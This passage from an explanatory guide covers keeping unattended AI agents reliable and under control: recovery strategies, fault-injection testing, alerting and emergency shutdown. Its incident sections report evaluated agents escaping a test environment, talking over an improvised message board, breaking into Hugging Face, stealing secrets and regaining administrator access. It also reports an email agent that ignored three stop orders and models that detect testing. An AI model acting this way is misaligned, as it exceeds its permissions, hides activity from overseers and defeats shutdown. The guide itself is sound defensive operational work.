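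The researchers tested the design on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and seven kinds of fault. In one experiment, they gave three methods the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | Success with 1 attempt | With 2 attempts | With 3 attempts | With 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by kind of failure | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Replan everything | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
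| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Choosing the right response to a failure helps most when few attempts are allowed. Simple retries do almost as well with five attempts, and two attempts with simple retries match one attempt with the more elaborate method. In a separate test, removing the classification step reduced success from 99.3% to 95.7%, so the benefit seems to come from choosing the right action.

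The size of the benefit in real use is unclear. The researchers designed the tasks, faults and recovery rules themselves. They describe the faults as matched across methods, but each fault's random seed depended partly on the method, so the methods may have faced different faults. The seed also changed with each attempt, so a retry could make a fault disappear. Simple retries succeeded in 73% of the tasks with outdated information, but a real outdated source would usually return the same information again. In a small test with a live model, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs.

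The researchers also tested tools that returned plausible but wrong results without an error message. Without a verifier, the self-healing harness passed on wrong answers in 17.6% of cases, compared with 14.6% for simple retries. With a verifier it passed on none, but this verifier used the tasks' own success criteria. A verifier without access to those criteria is unlikely to do as well.

### Switching to another model

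When a provider fails, the harness can send its calls to a different model. This is easy to set up because most providers offer similar interfaces, but it replaces the part of the system that makes the decisions. Suresh Babu and Agrawal warn that a substitute tool has to match the original in meaning, permissions and side effects. The same concerns apply to a substitute model.

The new model may follow the same instructions differently. In Li's experiments, for example, weaker models repeated writes after a lost confirmation far more often than frontier models did. An operator who tested the payment process with a frontier model therefore knows little about how safe it is with a weaker one.

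A more expensive fallback can use up the budget. In the earlier example of a 200-call run at $1 per million tokens, the first 100 calls cost $10.40. If the harness then switches to a model that costs $5 per million, the $60 limit stops the run after about 40 more calls.

The fallback model may also have a smaller context window. By call 101 in that example, the accumulated text is 205,000 tokens long, which is too long for a model with a 200,000-token window. The harness then has to summarise the history just as the new model takes over, and the summary may leave out some of the limits on the model's work.

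The written terms may allow only one named model, and the company may not be allowed to send its ledger to a second provider. The list of authorised actions should therefore include the fallback model from the start, with its own key and spending limit. If the fallback is listed only for emergencies, it could start in read-only mode and make payments only after passing the same tests as the main model.

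An agent can reasonably continue after a failure when the remaining work is easy to check and undo, such as sorting invoices. Pausing is safer when the next action is irreversible and the check that normally precedes it is unavailable, when nobody knows the outcome of an earlier action, or when the agent would need a permission it doesn't have. If the plan is wrong, a different model given the same plan will probably repeat the error.

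Pausing at the wrong moment can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave both the old and the new copy unusable. The operator therefore has to decide in advance where the agent can safely pause, and reserve enough time and money for it to reach the next safe point.

### Planning within a budget

An agent can run out of its resource budget. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the usual way of enforcing limits suits ordinary programs better than agents. An operating system gives a program a fixed amount of memory or time and ends it when it exceeds that amount. Ending an agent this way can come too late to prevent an expensive or irreversible action, and it can destroy plans and knowledge that took hours to build up.

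Foster proposes that an agent should consider its budget when planning, which can include money, time, tokens and risk. The agent would use more of its budget on a valuable goal. As the budget ran low, it would simplify its approach, accept lower quality or ask for more money. The system running the agent would predict its consumption and intervene before the budget ran out. Foster offers this as a research agenda and reports no experiments.

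The proposal addresses a weakness of hard limits. If the accounting agent spends its last dollar in the middle of a comparison, it can't report what it has finished. But Foster says that an agent has to monitor its own consumption to degrade gracefully, and agents may do this badly.

One reason is that later calls cost more than earlier ones. Halfway through the 200-call run, the agent has spent about 10 cents a call. If it assumes the second half will cost the same, it underestimates that half by $20. The agent also can't include costs it doesn't see, such as the API charges from the scripts in dev112's case.

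Even accurate information may not lead to a better plan. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that agents usually ignored evidence against their errors. They also found that running out of budget contributed to 18 of the failures. Agents can also overreact to information about their limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish work too early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, and showing some models how much money remains might have a similar effect.

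The operator can let the agent plan while the gateway keeps the accounts. Before each turn, the harness adds the gateway's figures for the money spent, the money left and the expected cost of the next call. For a $60 run, the rules could be:

- At $45, the agent chooses which unfinished work to complete and drops the rest.
- At $55, the harness allows it only to save its state and write its report.
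- At $60, the gateway refuses further calls.

The $5 reserve is enough for about 12 calls with a 400,000-token history. The agent may ask for more money, but only the contact can approve it, because an agent trying to finish its task has an incentive to overstate the task's value.

### An answer that no agent produced

A fallback can hide the failure it was meant to handle. Wang and colleagues found an example in Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed agent runs that researchers use to study which agent caused a failure. In 58 of these runs, an orchestrator agent directed several others, which browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran commands.

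In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the program crashed. In 25 of those, the script that ran the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A reader who saw only the output would have thought the agents had finished and got the question wrong.

The people who labelled the runs also blamed the agents. They attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browsed the web. An operator who relied on those labels might spend days improving the browsing agent while the content filter kept ending the runs.

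A harness should never fill an empty result with a default that looks like a real answer. It can return a separate status, such as "stopped by a provider error at step 31, no answer", with any partial work. Programs that receive the result should check the status before using the answer. Otherwise, the accounting agent's harness could turn a crash into a report of zero unpaid invoices.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

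Asking a person for help is also a fallback, and it can fail when many systems need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

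According to Waymo's filing to California's transport regulator (Waymo, 2026), lights began to fail at around noon, and requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the regulator's definition counts as needing outside help, though Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

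SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is just under 4% of 1,593 and matches Waymo's figure. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is almost certainly the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

The city's account of the consequences is more serious than Waymo's. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move and declines to speculate about other effects on their work. SFCTA reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo's telephone line for emergency workers was also overloaded. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

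At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car. Its explanation of the backlog is plausible and fits the known figures, but nobody outside the company can tell how understaffed the service was.

In an invented example, the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than 27 minutes. If the company had suspended the service after five minutes, only 50 cars would have been waiting.

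Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Each car behaved as designed, but the design made the whole fleet depend on the same small group of people. It also treated stopping as the safe choice, although a car stopped in a junction blocks other traffic. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

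Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark an area as having no power, so cars there need fewer confirmations.

If 50 agents lose the same provider at 2 a.m. and each asks the on-call engineer what to do, the engineer gets 50 messages about one fault. The harness can combine requests with the same cause into one question and apply the answer to every agent. While they wait, the agents need a mode that is safe to stay in for hours, such as read-only work or a pause at a point where nothing is half finished.

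## Testing a system before leaving it alone

To find out whether the circuit breakers, read-only modes and watchdogs work, the operator has to cause failures on purpose while someone is there to deal with the results.

### A sequence of trials

Suppose a company wants its accounting agent to work unattended for 72 hours over a long weekend. The tests could go like this:

| Stage | Set-up | Condition for moving on |
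|---|---|---|
| Supervised runs | Twenty one-hour runs on copies of real invoices, with a simulated bank; a person reads every step | The bank's list of payments matches the invoices every time, and no invariant breaks |
| Fault tests | The same set-up, with deliberate faults | Every fault leads to the result the operator wrote down beforehand |
| Long trial | One 100-hour run at the normal workload, with the simulated bank; someone looks in several times a day | Memory, disk use, cost per turn and scores on known test tasks stay level |
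| Nights alone, read-only | Ten 8-hour nights with real data; the agent only drafts payments | A separate check finds no wrong draft |
| Longer periods with payments | 8 hours, then 24, then 72 | Several clean periods at each length; after a failure and its repair, the system goes back a stage |

The supervised runs come first because they take little time and reveal the most obvious mistakes. The fault tests come before the long trial because a system that can't recover from a crash could waste four days of testing. The long trial lasts longer than the planned weekend so that someone is present when the system first reaches its 72nd hour.

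The long trial should use as many parallel workers as the real job, a ledger of realistic size and a copy of a database that is already several months old. Some recent models detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, which is another reason to make the trial realistic.

Easy work needs a long trial too. In *Vending-Bench*, a benchmark from February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending business. The decisions are simple, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens. *Vending-Bench* reports that every model had runs that derailed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. These were the models of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones derail. But a one-hour trial could easily have missed these problems, and at $1 per million tokens, a 20-million-token run costs only about $20.

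### Which faults to inject

Fault injection means causing a failure deliberately to see how the system responds. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises stating the expected result before each test, because otherwise the test shows only that the system survived something. For the accounting agent, the list could look like this:

| Fault | How to cause it | What counts as a pass |
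|---|---|---|
| Killed worker | Kill the harness after the bank makes a payment but before the harness records it | A new worker continues, and the bank lists one payment per invoice |
| Full disk | Fill the volume that holds the log | The agent makes no payment that it can't log, and the contact gets a notice |
| Expired credential | Withdraw the bank token during the run | Payments stop, reading continues, and the agent uses no other credential |
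| Rate limit | Reject half of all model calls for 30 minutes | The harness reduces its workers, stays within its retry limit and later returns to full operation |
| Lost reply | Let a payment through but drop the bank's answer | The harness finds the payment or resends it with the same key |
| Changed data | Change a supplier's account number after the agent drafts the payment | A check stops the payment |
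| Unavailable person | Leave a request for approval unanswered all night | That payment waits, other invoices go ahead, and the agent doesn't treat silence as approval |

The operator should judge each test by the simulated bank's records, because an agent that has paid a bill twice usually reports success. LIMBO, the set of simulated services that Li used, includes several faults to test against, such as an on-call person who never answers. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering* describes an open-source program for running agents, with commands that simulate a dead agent, a rate limit, a missing file and a full disk.

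A system can pass a test and still leave work for a person. Jarmak killed a simple program after it had requested a merge from a code host but before it had recorded the result. The program restarted, requested the merge again and reported success. A more careful version requested the merge once, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. Only the second result counts as a pass, because the program had no way to determine whether the merge had gone through.

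A system that marks an action complete only when it has evidence can leave a lot of work unfinished. In Xu's test, the full system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when writes to the evidence log failed. The operator should therefore also decide how many unresolved payments are acceptable by morning.

### When to strike, and how often

The moment of the fault matters as much as its kind. Jarmak recommends killing the worker at five points around each outside action:

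1. before it sends the request
2. after it sends the request but before the service acts
3. after the service acts but before the worker receives the answer
4. after the worker receives the answer but before it saves the result
5. after it saves the result.

If the test program kills the worker after a set time, such as two seconds, it may miss the dangerous moment. It should instead wait for a specific event, kill the worker, and confirm that the kill happened at that point. It also must not give the new worker any information it wouldn't have in real use.

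Jarmak adds a control that should fail, a simple version of the harness that restarts from the first step after every crash without checking what it has already done. If it is killed after the service has acted, this version should produce a duplicate. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

Passing a test once is weak evidence that a system will pass it reliably. A system that mishandled 5% of lost replies would still pass 59 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). After 59 consecutive passes, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. Five passes only rule out rates above 45% at the same confidence level.

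Automated tests can produce 59 lost replies in an afternoon. In normal operation, an agent that makes 200 payments a night and loses one reply in a thousand would take 295 nights to produce as many.

Some tests should cause several faults in one run. Jarmak cites an experiment by Vogel and colleagues on three data-processing systems, in which the effect of a failure changed as more failures followed. Each crash may leave behind a locked file or a longer queue, so the third recovery can be slower than the first.

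The operator should repeat the tests after the system goes into service. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends testing at least monthly, with written criteria for which fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take.

### What fault benchmarks have found

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. It measured recovery only on tasks the agent completed in the normal run, so that a lack of basic ability wouldn't count as poor recovery.

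In tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, agents completed 79% of the normal runs. When a service carried out a request but its reply was lost, a harness that simply retried recovered in 21% of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. The recovery rate was 97% when every service accepted idempotency keys. The models were the same, so recovery depends heavily on the retry rule and the services. Recovery rates also varied widely between the 12 tasks, and the 95% interval for Gemini with simple retries runs from 3% to 44%.

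The timing of the fault made a large difference here too. Simple retries recovered in 78% of cases when the fault struck before the service had changed anything, but never on the four tasks where a fault could interrupt a change halfway. Checking the state before retrying raised the recovery rate on those four tasks to 26%, with all the successes on one task. On another, an interrupted git operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. The accounting agent's tests should therefore include a batch of payments that stops halfway.

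*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a mix of faults based on problem reports from 1,774 public software projects that provide tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. With the faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs. An operator who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the drop in scores. The larger of the two open models, with about 120 billion parameters, handled the faults no better than the one with 20 billion.

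Some of the fall was unavoidable because about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and an agent can't complete a task if the only suitable tool never works again. An agent that honestly reports the broken tool may then get a low score, although the same report would pass in the accounting agent's tests.

Wrong data is harder for agents to handle than an error message. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed an average of 92% of the tests in which a tool failed openly and 48% of those with poor data. Some of the models are older, such as GPT-4.1 mini, so current agents may do better. The documentation of AgentChaos, which injects faults into the model's own replies, also lists cut-off and empty replies among the most harmful faults because they spread without an obvious error.

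Small benchmarks can also exaggerate differences between faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) names rate limits as the most damaging fault because they lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with a mixture of faults. With 80 attempts per condition, that is a difference of two attempts. Rewording the tasks and adding distractions and corrections had a larger effect, lowering the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. The supervised runs should therefore include requests worded by several people.

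### The Remote Agent deadlock

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent, an AI system that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities, took control of the probe Deep Space 1. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team prepared. They ran hundreds of variations on simple simulators, tested the most likely faults on a more realistic machine, and tested mainly normal operation on machines with real flight hardware. Ten tests on one of those machines took four weeks. The team also planned a 12-hour trial in flight before the full six-day test.

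In March, shortly before the flight, the mission set new limits on the use of the engine and camera, so the team compressed the six days into two. This removed the slack between activities, and the planning software sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. A shorter run can therefore be harder than a long one. In May, an unrelated problem with the spacecraft took up a week, and the mission skipped the 12-hour trial.

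Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. on 17 May. At about 7 a.m. the next day, it became clear that Remote Agent had failed to turn off the engine as planned. Its executive, the part that carries out plans, was stuck, but the rest of the software and the spacecraft were healthy.

Two of the executive's tasks had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The first task would check whether a new event had arrived and, if not, pause until the next one. In flight, an event arrived between the check and the pause, so the task missed it. The second task couldn't send another event until the first one responded. This had never happened in more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground.

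*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they examined part of the executive in 1997 with a model checker, which goes through every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. The checker found five errors, one of which had the same form as the deadlock two years later.

But the check covered only the code that kept tasks from making conflicting demands on the spacecraft. The researchers were trying out the method, not approving the software for flight, and the code that later failed hadn't been written yet. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. After the flight, with only a general hint about where to look, the researchers identified about 700 suspicious lines and found the deadlock with a model checker in a weekend.

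The same method suits the queues, locks and counters in an agent's harness, because a simplified model of them has a manageable number of states. The method can't cover everything a language model might do.

The team quickly wrote a correction, but the people running the mission refused to install it because it had not been tested enough. The uncorrected software ran a new six-hour plan that Friday, with a procedure ready in case the deadlock recurred, and achieved the remaining goals.

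### How little a clean record proves

The 300 clean hours on the ground were weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−λT). This equals 5% when λT is about 3, which gives

λ ≈ 3/T

If a system runs for T hours without failing, 3/T is a 95% upper bound on its hourly failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. After 300 failure-free hours, the bound is 0.01 failures an hour, so a two-day run could still have up to a 38% chance of failing (1 − e^(−0.01 × 48)).

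| Clean hours | Upper bound for an 8-hour run | Upper bound for a 72-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 63% | over 99% |
| 200 | 11% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 4% |

After 200 clean hours, the accounting agent could therefore still have up to about a 66% chance of failing during its 72-hour weekend. This is the worst case consistent with the record, not a forecast, and an operator who knows similar systems may have good reason to expect better. Lowering the bound to 10% by testing alone takes about 2,050 clean hours, which is 85 days for one copy or about nine days for ten copies running in parallel.

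The calculation assumes that failure is equally likely in every hour, which is wrong when the risk increases with running time, as it does in software ageing. Suppose the agent's log fills the disk after 60 hours, and each new run starts with an empty log. Twenty-five 8-hour runs would give 200 hours without a failure, but every 72-hour run would fail.

Counting whole runs avoids this assumption. If n runs of the full length all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 63% after three 72-hour runs and just under 10% after 29. The total time needed is about the same as before, but every run includes the late hours.

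If 29 such runs are too expensive, the operator can make some faults appear sooner. If the disk had a quarter of the space, the same log would fill it after 15 hours. This works only for faults the operator has thought of.

The test sequence needs many short runs as well as a very long one, because many errors start in the first few steps, when the agent interprets the task. A 200-hour run tests those steps only once.

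The record also applies only to the version that produced it. Jarmak points out that a new model, prompt or harness reopens the question of whether the system can be left alone. After a small change to one tool, repeating the fault tests and one long run may be enough, but a new model should start again with supervised runs. An operator who changes models every two months will never collect 85 clean days on one version.

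### Giving an agent more authority

A clean record on one kind of action is weak evidence that an agent will handle another kind well. Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each kind and widening the agent's authority one step at a time. The accounting agent might first sort invoices without supervision, then pay known suppliers up to $500, and only later pay larger amounts.

The record should include rejected and corrected proposals as well as approved ones. If a reviewer corrects the account number in every payment before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but every payment would go to the wrong account without the reviewer. Jarmak mentions a practitioner's suggestion to remove the review once people approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurements support this threshold. The measured rate is also less precise when there are few cases. Nine unchanged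 approvals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 60% to 98%, while 90 out of 100 narrow the range to between 83% and 94%.

When mistakes are rare and expensive, testing may never provide enough evidence to leave an agent alone. Suppose the company would let it pay new suppliers unattended only if fewer than one payment in a thousand went wrong. By the same reasoning as before, showing this would take about 3,000 correct payments in a row. If the company gains ten new suppliers a month and counts the first payment to each as a test, it would need 25 years. A person should therefore keep approving these payments.

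## Alerting people and stopping a run

An unattended run may need a decision at 3 a.m. The operator has to settle in advance which decisions justify a phone call, which can wait for office hours (such as approving payments to new suppliers), and which the harness should make by itself.

### What should wake someone

A phone call at night makes sense if waiting until morning would make things worse and a person can do something that software can't. If the harness can safely prevent the harm, it should act first and report afterwards. For the accounting agent, the rules could look like this:

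| Event at 3 a.m. | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a credential that isn't in its written terms | Stop the run, then phone | Someone has to find out what the credential reached |
| The agent's machine tries to contact many unknown internal systems, and the firewall blocks every attempt | Phone, and stop the run if nobody answers within 15 minutes | This could be a harmless fault or the start of something worse |
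| The bank doesn't confirm a $40,000 payment due at 8 a.m. | Hold the payment and phone | Only a person can call the bank |
| The run reaches its spending limit | Stop the run and report in the morning | The run can't do anything more overnight |
| The model provider is down | Pause and report in the morning | The engineer can't repair it |
| A payment to a new supplier needs approval | Set it aside until morning | The other invoices can go ahead |

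In the ladder of modes, the contact gets a phone call whenever a run stops, but the call can wait until morning if the run stopped at its spending limit.

The engineer doesn't have to be sure that something is wrong before stopping a run. Suppose stopping costs $50 in lost work and the possible harm would cost $5,000. If stopping now would prevent all of the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 50/5,000, or 1%. The calculation changes if the run has to reach a safe point first, for example because it is halfway through moving a database.

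### An alert that someone can act on

An alert that reads "Anomaly in run 118, severity high" forces a half-asleep engineer to log in and investigate before deciding anything. This one allows a decision from bed:

```text
02:15  ACCOUNTING RUN 118: decision needed by 02:30

What happened:   Since 02:11, its machine has tried to contact 212
                 internal addresses that aren't on its list.
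                 The firewall blocked every attempt.
Can reach now:   Ledger and supplier emails (read only);
                 bank payments, $3,800 left of tonight's $5,000
Stopping costs:  About $50 of repeated work. No payment is in
                 progress. 63 invoices would wait until morning.
Earlier alerts:  Same pattern on 3 June, closed as "cause known"
If no answer:    At 02:30 the harness stops the run and revokes
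                 its credentials.
Reply STOP or CONTINUE.
```

With $3,800 at risk and a $50 cost of stopping, the engineer should reply STOP unless the chance of harm is below about 1.3%.

The harness should fill in these lines from the written terms, the gateway's records and the firewall's log. If the agent wrote the alert, it could repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem. The list of what the run can reach has to show what its credentials allow, which may be far more than the task needs. For example, PocketOS believed its token could only be used to manage web addresses.

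Calling a second person helps, but the system still needs a default action if neither answers. If two engineers each answer within 15 minutes on 80% of nights, and they miss calls independently, both will miss the call on 4% of nights. They are more likely to both miss it on a public holiday.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

Suppose a company runs 50 agents a night, and each has a 0.2% chance of a serious fault. A check catches 95% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy runs. The on-call engineer would get about 2.5 false calls a night and one real call every ten or eleven nights, so about one call in 27 would be real. An engineer who gets that many false calls will soon start dismissing calls without looking.

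The harness could make a second check, using different evidence, before it phones anyone. If this check confirms 90% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms, the engineer gets a call about every five nights, and four in ten calls are for real faults. However, the share of serious faults that wake someone falls from 95% to about 86%. The harness should therefore list the unconfirmed alarms in the morning report and move the affected runs to read-only mode for the rest of the night.

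Requests for approval wear people out in a similar way. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 requests needs an hour and 40 minutes, and the last 50 probably get less attention than the first 50. A better approach is to let the agent act without approval within set limits, so the reviewer sees only the unusual cases.

The operator can measure how carefully people review requests by adding some deliberately wrong ones, which the harness will block even if someone approves them. A reviewer who rejects 14 of 20 of these has an estimated catch rate of 70%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If the rate falls late in a shift, the shifts are too long or the reviewer gets too many requests.

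Alerts that never lead to action need a better threshold or should be removed. But an alert isn't false just because someone has found its cause, since a known cause can still be dangerous.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) is the main account of OpenAI's side.

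| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| Saturday 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation doesn't have to stop |
| Sunday 5 July | After agents overload an internal service, a second alert leads OpenAI to take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
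| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28, to 13 July, 14:14 | Agents carry out the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| Sunday 19 July | A third alert arrives at 12:03, and OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its own agents were responsible |
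| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce attacks, so the scanning may have looked normal once they knew where it came from. But the agents had no permission to attack the research network, and pausing would only have delayed an internal test.

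A pause on 27 June might not have been enough to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI's response on 5 July went much further, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams calls OpenAI's failure to add enough monitoring at that point "nothing short of negligence".

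According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response weren't aware of the message board or didn't grasp its significance, even though one team had seen agents using it in late May and responders had found it again on 27 June. An alert should therefore list earlier alerts about the same task, including closed ones.

### Four and a half days

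The attack consisted of about 17,600 recorded actions, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of 163 an hour over almost 108 hours. Saturday 11 July accounted for 44% of them, based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. About 700 agents took part, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

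The agents spent most of the first two days preparing. They first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July, shared stolen credentials with each other 26 minutes later, and ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07. An operator who stopped them an hour after the first theft would have been too late to protect those credentials, but would have stopped them more than ten hours before they ran the commands.

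Hugging Face's monitoring connected the warning signs but rated their severity too low and didn't alert the on-call staff, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The security team had cut off network access before the last recorded action, so the team must have noticed the breach by the early afternoon of 13 July, at most 58 hours after the first theft.

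OpenAI took longer, discovering its part in the intrusion a week after the attack ended. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

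Responders were also slower than the agents on 19 July. They began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, at 14:43, the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

All three of OpenAI's alerts and the busiest part of the attack came at a weekend. An unattended system needs the same response at weekends as on weekdays. Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

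### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to more of its research and evaluations, and aims to cover every model that can use tools. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and whoever responds may end the experiment.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the alert was about real activity and the on-call staff would not have had to decide whether stopping was necessary. On 19 July, it would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

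OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to a page, and on tools for stopping all evaluations of a certain kind at once. A new protocol will define which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. IANS recommends similar thresholds and counts unauthorised access, scanning and attempts to bypass controls as incidents, a definition that would have covered the scanning on 27 June.

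OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this kind of behaviour in mind, so detecting this incident is an easy test. A better test would be whether the monitoring detects a different kind of misbehaviour.

The number of false alarms will also matter, and OpenAI hasn't published that number. If a monitor covered 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, responders would get ten false alarms a day and could spend up to five hours on them. They might then feel pressure to dismiss alerts quickly, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

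### Stopping a run completely

The stop command should go to the harness, the gateway and the cloud account, which can enforce it whatever the model does. Messaging the agent isn't a reliable way to stop it. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, kept deleting emails after three orders to stop.

Ending the main process isn't enough either, because much of what a run has started can continue without it:

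| What remains | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| The supervisor | Restart the harness |
| A background program with its own key | Keep calling paid services, as dev112's scripts did |
| A scheduled job | Start the work again hours later |
| A cloud machine | Keep running programs and costing money |
| A request in a queue | Make a payment after the agent has stopped |
| An account or key that the agent created | Give the next run access it shouldn't have |

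OpenAI's case is an example of the last danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require anything from the earlier run to be active.

For a planned stop, the harness can let the current action finish and save a checkpoint first. In an emergency, the operator should go straight to the following steps:

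1. **Block new actions.** The gateway refuses all model and tool calls from the run, and the supervisor and job launcher stop starting new copies. OpenAI blocked all new launches of ExploitGym as well as ending the active runs.
2. **Revoke credentials.** This includes every key the run could have read, even if the logs don't show that it took them. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. The company also replaced credentials for systems that the agents hadn't directly accessed.
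3. **End the whole process tree.** On Linux, one command can end every process in the run's control group, including programs that the agent started in the background.
4. **Remove scheduled jobs and cloud machines.** The operator compares the current lists with those from before the run. Machines should be disconnected and their disks copied before anyone deletes them, since they may hold the only evidence. New user accounts have to go too. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that the models had created.
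5. **Account for requests in flight.** As after a crash, the operator asks the bank or other service about every action without a recorded result. Revoking a key may not cancel a payment that the bank has already accepted.
6. **Preserve logs.** The trajectory, the gateway's records and the cloud provider's logs go into storage that the run's credentials never reached.
7. **Verify that nothing still runs.** The operator checks the providers' own records for new requests, machines and charges.

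The operator revokes credentials before ending processes because an overlooked program can do much less harm without a working key. The gateway should keep logging refused requests, because they show that something is still running.

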